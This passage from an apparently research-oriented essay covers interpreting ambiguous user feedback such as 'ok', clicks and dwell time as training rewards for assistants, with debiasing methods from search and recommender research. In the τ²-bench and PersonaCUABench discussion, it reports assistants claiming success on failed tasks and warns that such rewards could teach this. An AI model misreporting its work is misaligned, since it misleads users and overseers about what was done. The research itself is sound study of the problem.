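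In Kongsilp's simulation, a short acceptance such as "ok, thanks" was also an unusually reliable sign of approval. The instructions gave it as an example of accepting a purchase without fuss, and the simulated user never accepted this way when the assistant bought nothing or the wrong kind of product. Real users also write "ok, thanks" when they have given up, so the experiments show the harm of misreading warm thanks but provide little evidence about misreading a plain "ok".

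### Thanks for a failure the user can't see

A reader can also interpret approval correctly and still label a failure as a success. Kongsilp found this in τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which an assistant changes bookings and orders in a database. The simulated customer sees only the conversation, so if the assistant says it has cancelled a flight, the customer can't check.

Two sizes of Qwen3 worked there for 30 days, with three runs for each size and judge. Of the conversations the two-question reader accepted, 80% had failed. In one, a customer asked the assistant to cancel all their upcoming flights, but it didn't complete the task. The customer replied, "C'est parfait. Merci pour votre aide. That is all I needed." The reader scored this reply 100 with a confidence of 0.99, correctly judging that the customer was satisfied.

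Even informative approval can be mostly wrong if the assistant rarely succeeds. Before training, the reader found approval after 50% of successful retail tasks and only 6% of failed ones. The 0.6-billion-parameter model completed about 5% of retail tasks. At that rate, the share of approvals that follow a failure is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.06}{0.95 \times 0.06 + 0.05 \times 0.50} \approx 70\%$$

For a model that completes 18% of the tasks, it would be about 35%. In the airline tasks, approval was more common after failures (30%) than after successes (6%).

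Training on these labels did not help the larger model, which has 1.7 billion parameters. Its score across all exam tasks fell from 23% to 4%. The score also fell when the true outcome was the judge, to 13%, perhaps because three quarters of the model's examples came from airline tasks. With three runs each, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. The airline results are clearer, since the model's score rose from 28% to 35% with the true outcome as judge and fell from 25% to 2% with the reader as judge.

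People who read the conversations did no better at spotting failures. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), three people rated 150 conversations from the same benchmark without knowing the outcome. Of the conversations they rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample. A language model did better when it could see the customer's goal and the assistant's actions in the database. Of the conversations it accepted, 20.0% had failed, compared with 40.2% of all those it judged.

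Some of these failures may be less serious than the benchmark suggests. Zhou and colleagues used an earlier version, and their participants judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful. The researchers argue that this is partly because the pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish an incomplete task from a request that the assistant was right to refuse. But the participants couldn't see the database either, so they may have missed some real failures.

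Ordinary replies can work well as labels when users do see the result. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024), people described abstract shapes and a model tried to select the right ones. The prompt for reading their feedback listed "okay" and moving on as typical signs of approval, but instructed the model to lean towards negative if a reply sounded neutral. After six rounds of training on these labels, the model's success rate rose from 31% to 82%. People knew which shapes they wanted and had to correct any mistake to win, so an "okay" after a selection usually meant the selection was right.

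A developer can sometimes create these conditions by showing users what the assistant has done. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, asked simulated users to judge work done on copies of real websites. In 800 attempts that the benchmark marked as failures, the users thought the task was done 56% of the time when the assistant handed it over, but only 27% of the time after seeing what had changed on the site. Some were right to be satisfied, because they had asked the assistant to stop before the final step.

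The assistant's summary is a poor substitute for showing the changes. Excluding attempts where users had asked the assistant to stop, users believed 55% of unsuccessful tasks were done when the assistant misreported the outcome, compared with 41% when it didn't. A reward based on users' first reactions could therefore teach an assistant to report success it hasn't achieved, even if the feedback reader never mistakes politeness for approval.

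## What clicks and dwell time taught search and recommender systems

Search engines record which results people click, and early systems often treated every click as an endorsement of the page. But people also click for reasons unrelated to quality, such as the order of the results, so clicks have the same weakness as "ok". Researchers have been measuring these reasons since the early 2000s and can correct for some of them. None of this work used replies to a chatbot, but most of the mathematics would be the same for them.

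### Why people click the first result

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) used an eye tracker to see which search results people looked at before they clicked. Students at Cornell University used Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. The researchers got usable eye recordings from 29 students in a first phase and 16 in a second. In the second phase, a program altered some results pages by swapping the top two results or reversing the whole list, and none of the students suspected anything. Separately, five judges ranked the results by how promising their summaries looked.

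The students looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked the first far more. This may be because Google put the better result first, so the researchers compared the clicks with the judges' rankings. The table combines the normal and swapped pages and counts the searches in which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results.

| Judges' opinion | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
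|---|---|---|
| First result more promising | 34 | 2 |
| Both equally promising | 20 | 4 |
| Second result more promising | 15 | 9 |

Students chose the first result in 15 of the 24 cases where the judges thought the second was better. Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias, because the students seemed to rely on Google to put the best result at the top. The students also responded to quality, since they picked the second result more often when it was better.

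The quality of the other results mattered too. When the list was reversed, students clicked on worse results. Clicks on the top five positions went to results that the judges ranked 3.27 on average, compared with 2.67 on the other pages. A click therefore suggests that a result looked better than the alternatives, which may all have been poor. Similarly, a user who has received two broken formulas may praise a third that barely works.

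### Comparing results instead of counting clicks

Clicks were more reliable as comparisons. If a student clicked the third result but not the second, they had probably seen both and preferred the third. Joachims and colleagues found that preferences inferred this way agreed with the judges 80.8% of the time in the first phase. Guessing would have achieved 50%, and the judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. The rule was about as accurate on the altered pages. It works because students' trust in Google biases them towards higher results, so a student who skips one to click a lower result is acting against that bias.

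Another rule compared a clicked result with the unclicked one just below it. It scored even higher in the first phase, at 84.1%, but only 70.0% on reversed pages. Because Google's order was already good, the rule would have scored 62.4% even if students had blindly clicked the first result every time. Developers who test a feedback reader against expert labels could do a similar check by calculating its score if users typed "ok" without reading.

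Students also had to click before they could read the page, so their clicks were judgments of the summary. The first rule's agreement with the judges was 78.2% when they rated the pages, compared with 83.1% when they rated the summaries in the same phase. The difference could be due to chance, but it is in the expected direction.

People often reword a search that fails, as they do with a chatbot. The 2007 follow-up, *Evaluating the accuracy of implicit feedback from clicks and query reformulations*, found that such comparisons were also reasonably accurate when the results came from different versions of a query. This is encouraging for chat, where users usually see one answer at a time and can compare it only with earlier attempts.

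### Time spent reading, and success without a click

A person who clicks a result and returns two seconds later probably didn't find what they wanted, so developers began to measure dwell time, or how long someone stays on a page. For *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search* (2005), Fox and colleagues had people use a modified browser at work. It recorded their behaviour and asked how satisfied they were. The best predictions of satisfaction with individual pages combined clicks, time and how the person left the page, for example by going back to the results or closing the browser.

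A common rule counts a click as satisfied if the person stays on the page for at least 30 seconds. But someone can find a train time in five seconds, or spend ten minutes on a confusing page without learning anything. *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-Level Satisfaction* (Kim et al., 2014) showed that the time needed depends on the page's topic, length and difficulty. Kim and colleagues predicted satisfaction better by estimating how long satisfied and dissatisfied people stay on each kind of page.

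The meaning of reading time also varies by person and task. Joachims and colleagues cite one study in which reading time indicated interest in news stories and another, by Kelly and Belkin, in which it didn't indicate a document's relevance to a search.

Some successful searches produce no click. If a results page displays tomorrow's weather, someone checking for rain can read it and leave. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) named this "good abandonment" in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*. They examined abandoned searches from three countries and estimated that a significant share could have been good abandonments, more so on phones than on computers. They could judge whether a results page might have answered the question, but not whether the person was satisfied. Counting every abandoned search as a failure would penalize a search engine for answering questions directly.

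Voice assistants such as Siri and Cortana made clicks less useful, because people could speak their requests and hear the answers. In *Automatic Online Evaluation of Intelligent Assistants*, Jiang and colleagues (2015) labelled what the user and the assistant did at each step, such as giving a command, selecting an option or confirming an action, and predicted satisfaction from the sequence. A confirmation therefore didn't count as satisfaction by itself. Kiseleva and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting User Satisfaction with Intelligent Assistants*, concluded that researchers should measure satisfaction with a whole task instead of with each request. If someone asks for nearby restaurants, picks one and then gets directions to the wrong branch, the first two steps look successful but the task has failed.

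### Separating preference from confidence

Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008) studied television viewing in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*. They separated what a person's behaviour suggests from how strongly it suggests it. Let $r$ be how much of a programme a household has watched, where 1 is one complete viewing. The preference $p$ is 1 if the household watched any of it and 0 otherwise, and the confidence is

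$$c = 1 + \alpha r$$

The model learns to predict $p$, and errors are weighted more heavily when the confidence $c$ is high. With $\alpha = 40$, which worked well in their tests, a programme watched once has a confidence of 41 and one never watched has a confidence of 1. Not watching gets a low confidence because it is only weak evidence of dislike; the household may never have heard of the programme.

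They also noticed that people leave the television on after a programme ends, so they reduced $r$ for later programmes on the same channel, by half for the third and by about 98% for the fifth. A run of "ok"s from a user clicking through instructions might deserve a similar discount.

Assigning low confidence to weak signals limits the harm from any one misleading signal, but it doesn't remove a bias they all share. If each weak signal counts a hundredth as much as a clear one, 10,000 weak signals still count as much as 100 clear ones. Weak signals are usually more common, so a developer also needs to correct how they are interpreted.

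### Correcting for what people see

The simplest correction assumes that people click a result if they examine it and find it relevant:

$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{examined}) \times P(\text{relevant})$$

Suppose everyone examines the top result and 10% of people examine the tenth. If the top result is relevant to 20% of people and the tenth to 50%, the results' click rates are 20% and 5%. Dividing each click rate by the probability of examination gives 20% and 50%, which correctly ranks the tenth result above the top one.

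In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) built this division into the training of a search engine, using a method called inverse propensity weighting. A propensity is the probability that a user gives a signal for reasons other than quality; here, it is the probability that they examined that position. Each click counts as one divided by its propensity, so a click on the tenth result in the example counts ten times as much as one on the first. Weighting also avoids a problem with the earlier comparison method, which can only detect preferences that go against the displayed order and tends to produce models that reverse that order.

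To estimate the propensities, the researchers ran a small experiment on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, they swapped the top result with one chosen at random from the first 21 positions. Since the article was the same in either position, any change in how often people clicked it was due to the position. The propensity at the least-examined position was about 12% of that at the top, so a click there counted roughly eight times as much as one at the top.

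They then trained two versions of the search engine on about 7,200 clicks, one with weights and one without. To compare them fairly, they mixed the two versions' results on the same page and recorded which version's results people clicked more. The weighted version won 95 times, lost 60 times and tied 102 times. It also beat the search engine's existing hand-tuned ranking by 87 to 48, with 83 ties.

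In simulations, more clicks barely improved the unweighted method, because the extra clicks had the same bias. The weighted method kept improving, but it did worse when there were few clicks, because a handful of heavily weighted ones could distort the result. Capping the weights reduced this problem. Overestimating a small propensity was also safer than underestimating it, because underestimating makes the weights too large.

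Real logs contain problems that a model of examination leaves out. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) suggests that invalid clicks and deliberate attacks may interfere with learning propensities from a search log. It instead used fixed weights based on click rates, with the weights rising from 1 for the top result to 2.51 for the tenth.

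### Why weighting can't remove false clicks

People sometimes click results that turn out to be irrelevant. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel proved that these false clicks don't change which ranking is best if their rate among examined results is the same at every position. After weighting, they then raise every irrelevant result's score by the same amount. Acknowledgments misread as approval are harmless under the same condition.

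Trust bias breaks this condition, because people are more likely to click an irrelevant result when it is near the top. In 2019, Agarwal and colleagues proposed a model with separate click rates for relevant and irrelevant results at each position. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, showed that it can be written as a straight line. Let $R$ be the probability that a result is relevant, $b$ the click rate on irrelevant results in that position, and $s$ the extra click rate on relevant ones. Then

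$$P(\text{click}) = b + sR \qquad\text{so}\qquad R = \frac{P(\text{click}) - b}{s}$$

This is called an affine correction because it subtracts one number and divides by another. In this invented example, everyone examines the first position and 20% of people examine the fifth. Among those who examine a result, 90% click it if it is relevant. If it is irrelevant, 40% click it in the first position and 10% in the fifth.

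| | First position | Fifth position |
|---|---|---|
| True relevance, $R$ | 20% | 40% |
| Click rate on irrelevant results, $b$ | 40% | 2% |
| Extra click rate on relevant results, $s$ | 50% | 16% |
| Observed click rate | 50% | 8.4% |
| After weighting by examination | 50% | 42% |
| After the affine correction | 20% | 40% |

Weighting brings the two results closer together but still ranks the wrong one first. A different weight for the first position could put this pair in the right order, but it wouldn't work in general. A completely irrelevant result in that position gets a click rate of 40%, and no weight above zero turns 40% into 0%, so the system has to subtract the false clicks.

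Agarwal and colleagues had tried to solve the problem by giving less weight to clicks in positions where many are false. In the example, their formula gives 35% for the first result and 38% for the fifth, which ranks them correctly. But it would give 28% to a completely irrelevant result in the first position and only 23% to a result in the fifth position that is relevant to 20% of people. Their method did improve search through emails and other personal documents, so an imperfect correction can still be worth using.

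Vardasbi and colleagues proved that no set of weights corrects trust bias in general. Weights work only when moving up the page multiplies the click rates on relevant and irrelevant examined results by the same factor. If people click relevant and irrelevant results equally often, clicks contain no information about relevance, so $s$ is 0 and the affine correction is undefined. Similarly, an "ok" that users type equally often after good and bad answers would contain no information about whether an answer was good.

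The researchers tested their correction on two public collections of about 30,000 search queries each, with up to 8 million simulated clicks. With more than a million clicks, it did better than every form of weighting, and it came close to a model trained on the true relevance labels when position had a moderate effect on clicks. With fewer clicks, it did about as well as weighting or slightly worse. The simulated users behaved exactly as the trust-bias model assumes, so the correction would probably do less well with real users.

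A developer rarely knows $b$ and $s$ in advance. Vardasbi and colleagues estimated them from the same clicks they used for training, and the rankings were nearly as good even though the estimates weren't very accurate. Errors in $b$ seem to matter more. If every $s$ is too large by the same factor, all the relevance estimates shrink proportionally and the order stays the same, but an error in $b$ can leave some positions with too much credit.

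### Using a rare signal to interpret common ones

Another way to find out what an ambiguous signal means is to see how often a clearer one accompanies it. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried this on notifications that Twitter sent to millions of users. People could open a notification, reply to the tweet, watch its video or just look at it for a while. They could also click "See less often". The researchers assumed that nobody who clicked this valued the notification, so they used it as an anchor, a signal whose meaning is assumed. Favourites would have been a poor anchor because people also use them to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation.

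In the simplest version, whether people click "See less often" depends only on whether they valued the notification. Then for any behaviour, such as replying,

$$P(\text{not valued} \mid \text{reply}) = P(\text{not valued}) \times \frac{P(\text{see less} \mid \text{reply})}{P(\text{see less})}$$

Suppose users don't value half of their notifications, and they click "See less often" on 0.2% of all notifications but only 0.05% of those they reply to. The formula implies that they didn't value 12.5% of the notifications they replied to. A rarely used signal such as "See less often" can therefore help to interpret a much more common one, such as replies.

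This version failed on the real data. People often open a notification to find out what it is about before deciding they don't want more like it. If they click "See less often" on 0.6% of the notifications they open, the formula puts the share they didn't value at 150%. The researchers fixed this by modeling how opening a notification makes people more likely to click "See less often". Opening one from the phone's home screen then implied a 69% probability that the user valued it, while watching a video implied 77%, following a link 84% and replying 93%.

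The order of the behaviours is more informative than the exact percentages, which aren't literal measurements because the researchers assumed that users valued half of the notifications. They also judged the model partly by whether its results looked reasonable, and added the link between opening a notification and "See less often" after the earlier version produced implausible results.

The 93% for replies is still suspicious. Someone who is angry about a tweet may reply to say so and never click "See less often", and the model will then count the reply as a sign of value. An anchor can only reveal the kinds of dissatisfaction that lead people to use it. A developer who used complaints to interpret "ok"s would similarly miss users who politely give up instead of complaining.

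### What people engage with and what they say they want

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users in the United States (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). One set was the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm, which predicted what users would reply to, retweet or spend time on. The other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

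Users rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent tweets. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the algorithm would be rated higher than a random recent one about 52% of the time. For political tweets, the algorithm's choices scored 0.18 standard deviations lower, which corresponds to about 45%. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose their tweets. A developer who looked only at time spent would have concluded that users clearly preferred the algorithm's choices.

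One of the largest differences was in anger. Tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed 0.47 standard deviations more of it, and participants also felt angrier after reading them. When the researchers instead picked the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, the selection was less angry. It was also less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. People can sincerely ask for things that reinforce their views, much as they can approve of flattery and mean it.

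The participants came from an online survey platform and were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also rated about 20 tweets in a row, which may have tired them. These problems affected both sets of tweets, so they are unlikely to explain the difference between the two sets, but that difference could be larger or smaller for other users.

A later study supports the suspicion about replies. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values people said they held with those expressed in posts on X (formerly Twitter). The 715 US users in the study followed accounts whose posts broadly matched their values (average correlation 0.30), but the posts the algorithm promoted tended to express values less important to them (correlation −0.15).

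People tended to like and repost posts that matched their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies were almost unrelated to whether a post matched someone's values, with correlations of −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. Yet X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. The researchers suggest that people reply to posts they disagree with, and that the algorithm then shows them more of those posts. The exact correlations are uncertain because the researchers recorded only 961 likes, reposts and replies, about 65 of them replies.

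### Asking a small share of users

Many platforms now combine clicks with occasional surveys. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with 18 experts, including staff from seven large platforms. Five of the seven platforms asked users about individual posts or videos, for example whether a post was worth their time, and trained models to predict how everyone else would answer. A survey can go to a random sample of users, whereas most clicks and comments come from a small group of very active users.

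The predictions are weak, though. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its model explained about 4% of the variation. Such predictions can still be useful when a platform averages over millions of choices, but they are poor evidence of whether one person liked one post. The model's accuracy could also differ between subjects, such as cats and politics.

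Few people answer the surveys. Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" after someone has watched at least seven seconds or half of it. Users can tap "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" or "Uncertain", so nobody has to give an opinion they don't hold. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the question appears on about 0.5% of views and that fewer than 2% of those who see it respond, which works out to less than one answer per 10,000 views. Even if Kuaishou chose the viewers at random, the few who answer might not be typical.

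So few answers would have almost no effect if Kuaishou mixed them in with its billions of clicks and viewing times. Li and colleagues therefore gave the survey its own small set of parameters in the recommendation model and used the result to adjust the main ranking. In tests on live users, this improved Kuaishou's measures of satisfaction. The researchers also found that, on average, people engaged more than usual with videos they called satisfying and less with those they called dissatisfying. This suggests that the answers are meaningful, but the survey is most useful where it disagrees with behaviour, and an average can't show which is right in those cases.

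Surveys can also reach people who leave few other signals. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes a news recommender that uses surveys to learn about "passive" readers. Its developers rotate the questions to keep each survey short and are considering whether they need to reward people for answering. A reward would probably bring in more answers, including some from people who care mainly about the reward.

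How long a developer waits before measuring can matter as much as what they measure. In 2012, YouTube stopped optimising for clicks alone and began counting viewing time as well. Clicks fell at first, but more people kept using the site in the long run. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a Facebook experiment that removed several quality checks, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. Platforms typically test a change for only one or two weeks, and a test that short would probably have favoured removing the checks.

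## Correcting reply rates and anchoring them to outcomes

Replies to an assistant share two problems that search researchers found in clicks. Many satisfied users leave no signal, and some dissatisfied users leave a positive one. To correct for this, a developer has to know how often each happens. They can't learn that from the replies alone, so they also need a survey or a record of whether the work succeeded.

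### Satisfied users who leave no signal

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, developed ImplicitRM, a method for training reward models on actions such as copying an answer. They assume that a user copies an answer only if they like it and are also inclined to copy that kind of answer. Let $Y^{*}$ be 1 if the user likes the answer, $T$ be 1 if they are inclined to act, and $Y$ be 1 if they copy it. Then

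$$Y = Y^{*} \times T$$

This puts every user in one of four groups, three of which look the same in a log:

| Likes the answer | Inclined to copy | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A copy |
| Yes | No | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Nothing |
| No | No | Nothing |

ImplicitRM trains two small networks, one to estimate how likely users are to like a response and one to estimate how likely they are to act. Suppose the networks estimate that 60% of users like a certain joke and 30% are inclined to copy jokes. If a user doesn't copy it, the probability that they liked it anyway is

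$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.7}{1 - 0.6 \times 0.3} \approx 51\%$$

The preference network then trains on this probability instead of a label of 0. If $q$ is the probability that the user liked the response, given what they did, and $\hat{Y}$ is the network's own estimate, the loss is

$$L = -\big[q \log \hat{Y} + (1-q)\log(1-\hat{Y})\big]$$

The action network's loss has the same form, where $q$ is the probability that the user was inclined to copy (about 15% for the uncopied joke). Training alternates between recalculating these probabilities and updating the networks.

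Wang and colleagues tested the method on three collections of rated responses by simulating which good responses users would act on. The table gives $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average rating.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating silence as dislike | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Best of 14 other methods | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
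| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Older methods can thus also provide most of the improvement over treating silence as dislike. The simulation was also simpler than real use. The paper's main example is that people copy factual answers more readily than conversational ones, but the simulated users' chance of acting depended on how good the response was, not on the kind of request.

A more basic difficulty is that the equations treat liking and acting symmetrically. A copy rate of 18% could equally come from a joke that 60% of people like and 30% of those people copy, or from one that 30% like and 60% of those people copy. Wang and colleagues prove that their training is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct, but copying data alone can't guarantee that they are.

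For acknowledgments, the main problem with ImplicitRM is its assumption that a positive signal always means real preference. The method can find approval among users who gave no signal, but it treats everyone who copied an answer as having liked it, so it can't correct for false approval. Wang and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation and mention accidental clicks. Accidental copies are probably rare, but people often reply "ok" to responses they don't like. If 70% of users reply "ok" to "Shall I go ahead?", ImplicitRM would count all of them as having liked being asked, so its estimate of approval would be at least 70%.

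### Subtracting the "ok"s of dissatisfied users

The affine correction that search researchers developed for trust bias removes false positives. In this invented example, a user counts as satisfied if they were glad to get the response, so someone who answers a question but thinks it was unnecessary counts as dissatisfied.

| | Full answer | Confirmation question |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users who reply "ok" | 30% | 80% |
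| Dissatisfied users who reply "ok" | 5% | 60% |
| All users who reply "ok" | 20% | 70% |
| Satisfaction after correction | 60% | 50% |

As in search, the correction subtracts the "ok" rate among dissatisfied users from the observed rate, then divides by the difference between the rates for satisfied and dissatisfied users. The last row is $(20-5)/(30-5) = 0.6$ for the answer and $(70-60)/(80-60) = 0.5$ for the question. The question gets three and a half times as many "ok"s as the answer, but fewer users were satisfied with it.

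Researchers who use AI models to grade answers have adopted the same formula, which they call the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Rogan and Gladen used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the rates at which a grader accepts correct and incorrect answers.

The rates also show how strongly a single "ok" indicates satisfaction. By Bayes' rule, an "ok" after the full answer raises the probability that the user is satisfied from 60% to 90%. An "ok" after the confirmation question raises that probability only from 50% to 57%.

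Training a reward model requires a number for each reply, so *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to individual replies. If $r$ is 1 for an "ok" and 0 for anything else, the corrected label is $r$ minus the rate of "ok" among dissatisfied users, divided by the difference between the two rates.

| | "ok" | Any other reaction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 3.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
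| Confirmation question | 2 | −3 | 0.5 |

These labels average to the right satisfaction rates, even though a value like 380% is impossible for any one user. They also make a missing "ok" after a question important, because most people answer such questions and a user who doesn't is more likely to be dissatisfied.

Dividing by a small difference produces the large labels and also magnifies random error. With 100 users for each response, the observed rates of 20% and 70% have standard errors of about 4 and 4.6 percentage points. Dividing by 0.25 and 0.20 raises these to 16 and 23 points, so the developer can learn almost nothing from a 10-point difference in satisfaction. With 10,000 users each, the errors fall to 1.6 and 2.3 points and the difference is clear, provided the rates among satisfied and dissatisfied users are exactly right.

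### Finding the rates

Collecting more replies doesn't help estimate those rates. The observed 70% fits 50% satisfaction with the rates in the example, but it equally fits 90% satisfaction if 75% of satisfied users and 25% of dissatisfied users say "ok". Pan and colleagues note that such error rates generally can't be identified from noisy feedback alone, so the developer needs a calibration sample, a set of responses for which they know both the reply and whether the user was satisfied.

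Small errors in the rate estimated from the sample matter. If 65% of dissatisfied users say "ok" to confirmation questions instead of 60%, the corrected satisfaction falls from 50% to 33%. If 55% do, the corrected satisfaction rises to 60%, the same as for the full answer. To estimate the rate to within about 5 points, a developer would need survey responses from roughly 370 dissatisfied users who had received a confirmation question. If 2% of the users surveyed respond and half of those are dissatisfied, the developer would have to survey 37,000 such users. Those who respond may also say "ok" more or less often than those who don't.

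*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes choosing the mix of cases in the calibration sample to make the final estimate more precise. A developer can't choose satisfied and dissatisfied users in advance, but can survey users more often after the kinds of response whose rates are most uncertain.

Estimating the rates once and using them for every kind of response saves effort but can give wrong results. In the example, applying the full answer's rates to the confirmation question gives a satisfaction rate of 260%, which is clearly impossible. Smaller differences between the rates can produce a wrong number that looks plausible. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem when AI graders compared two models' answers to biology questions. One model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other, but the graders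 were much worse at judging its answers. With shared rates, the corrected estimates put it 33 points behind with one grader and 22 with another, and both confidence intervals excluded zero.

Separate rates removed the confident error but left little information. With one grader, the estimated difference was about zero, and its interval ran from −64 to +53 points. Fiedler got better results from PPI++, a method that starts from the labelled sample and adjusts it slightly:

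$$\text{estimate} = \text{satisfaction in sample} + \lambda\,(\text{"ok" rate in log} - \text{"ok" rate in sample})$$

The weight $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero when "ok" is a weak indicator of satisfaction, so a weak signal has little effect instead of being magnified. PPI++ found the right model in biology but overestimated the lead, putting it at about 14 points.

For the invented rates, the best weights are about 0.38 for the full answer and 0.24 for the question. With these weights, even unlimited "ok"s would improve the survey's precision only as much as adding 10% more respondents for the answer and 5% more for the question. A developer measuring average satisfaction with one kind of response should therefore rely mostly on the survey. Replies are more useful for training a reward model, which needs examples of far more kinds of response than a survey could cover.

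Pan and colleagues' method, CleanRM, tries to learn separate error rates for each response from a small clean sample. It adjusts its estimates until the corrected labels resemble the clean labels on similar responses. The researchers kept 5% of the training data clean and added simulated errors to the rest. On the same three collections that Wang and colleagues used, $R^2$ was 0.343, 0.483 and 0.803, compared with −0.187, 0.383 and 0.652 for training on the noisy labels. A version with a single error rate for all responses reached 0.100, 0.423 and 0.689, but it also had to assume that false positives and false negatives were equally common, so the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of separate rates.

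The results are encouraging for a developer with a few reliable labels, but the researchers generated the errors themselves. When they varied the error rate, they tested values from 5% to 20%, far below the 60% of dissatisfied users who say "ok" to a question in the example. A calibration sample can also go out of date after training, because the new version of the assistant may word its questions differently or ask them in different situations, which can change the rates.

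### What else the user could have replied

The correction treats an "ok" as a sign with certain error rates. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a way to reason about where those rates come from. They interpret feedback as a choice among the options a person had. To use their method, a developer specifies the set of options and says which outcome each option leads to. The probability of choosing option $c$ is then

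$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta R(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta R(c')}}$$

where $R(c)$ is how much the person values the outcome and $\beta$ is how reliably they choose the better option. In one of the paper's examples, a person switches off a robot. The alternative was to let it continue, so the robot should infer that stopping was better than what it was about to do.

Applied to "Shall I delete the old files?", the options are roughly "ok" and "no". Suppose the user values deleting the files at 2 and keeping them at 0, finds the question annoying at a cost of 1, and has a $\beta$ of 1. Then

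$$P(\text{ok}) = \frac{e^{2-1}}{e^{2-1} + e^{0-1}} = \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+1} \approx 88\%$$

The question has already interrupted the user by the time they answer, so the interruption doesn't affect which answer they give. Their "ok" is good evidence that they want the files deleted, but it isn't evidence of whether the assistant should have asked. To learn that, the developer has to compare asking with not asking.

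After receiving the finished letter, the user could praise it, ask for a change, move on or leave. An "ok" is more informative if complaining was a realistic alternative. Jeon and colleagues cite research in which people rewarded and punished a robot according to how well it did compared with their expectations, so some praise may only reflect low expectations.

The method depends on knowing which options the user considered, which is difficult when nobody has listed them for the user. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because they didn't notice the cheap ones. A robot that assumes they saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging. Similarly, a developer might assume that someone who typed "ok" had considered the thumbs-up button and decided against it, when most users never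 think about the button.

Freedman and colleagues used small simulated worlds to test what happens when a robot learns from a person's chosen route but is wrong about which routes the person could have taken. Most of these mistakes had little effect on what the robot did. The robot tended to be overconfident when it assumed too few options and underconfident when it assumed too many. In the worst cases, the robot assumed the person could have chosen the best option when they couldn't, and the person's actual choice looked like the worst one available, so the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted. Because the worlds were simple grids, the results show what can go wrong but not how often it would happen in chat.

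### Keeping confirmations as signs of progress

Discarding every go-ahead also loses information, because an assistant is more likely to get a "yes" when it proposes a sensible step than when it has misunderstood the problem. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses confirmations in a method called Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA), which counts them as progress rather than approval and combines them with a check of whether the task succeeded.

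FACA gives credit for everything the assistant did between two user messages. The user's next move counts as +1 if they confirm a proposal, close the conversation or provide information the assistant requested. It counts as −1 if they ask for clarification, challenge a proposal or change their mind. Vague replies count as 0. The assistant attempts each task several times, and the method compares reactions at the same point in different attempts:

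$$A = A_{\text{outcome}} + 0.5\,A_{\text{reaction}}$$

Each term measures how many standard deviations an attempt is above or below its group's average. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and at the third turn six users confirm while two object. A failed attempt gets −0.58 for its outcome. If its user confirmed, it also gets 0.58 for the reaction, but the reaction counts half, so the total is −0.29. The confirmation reduces the penalty for the failure but doesn't cancel it. If all eight users confirm, the reaction term is zero, because the reactions don't distinguish the attempts.

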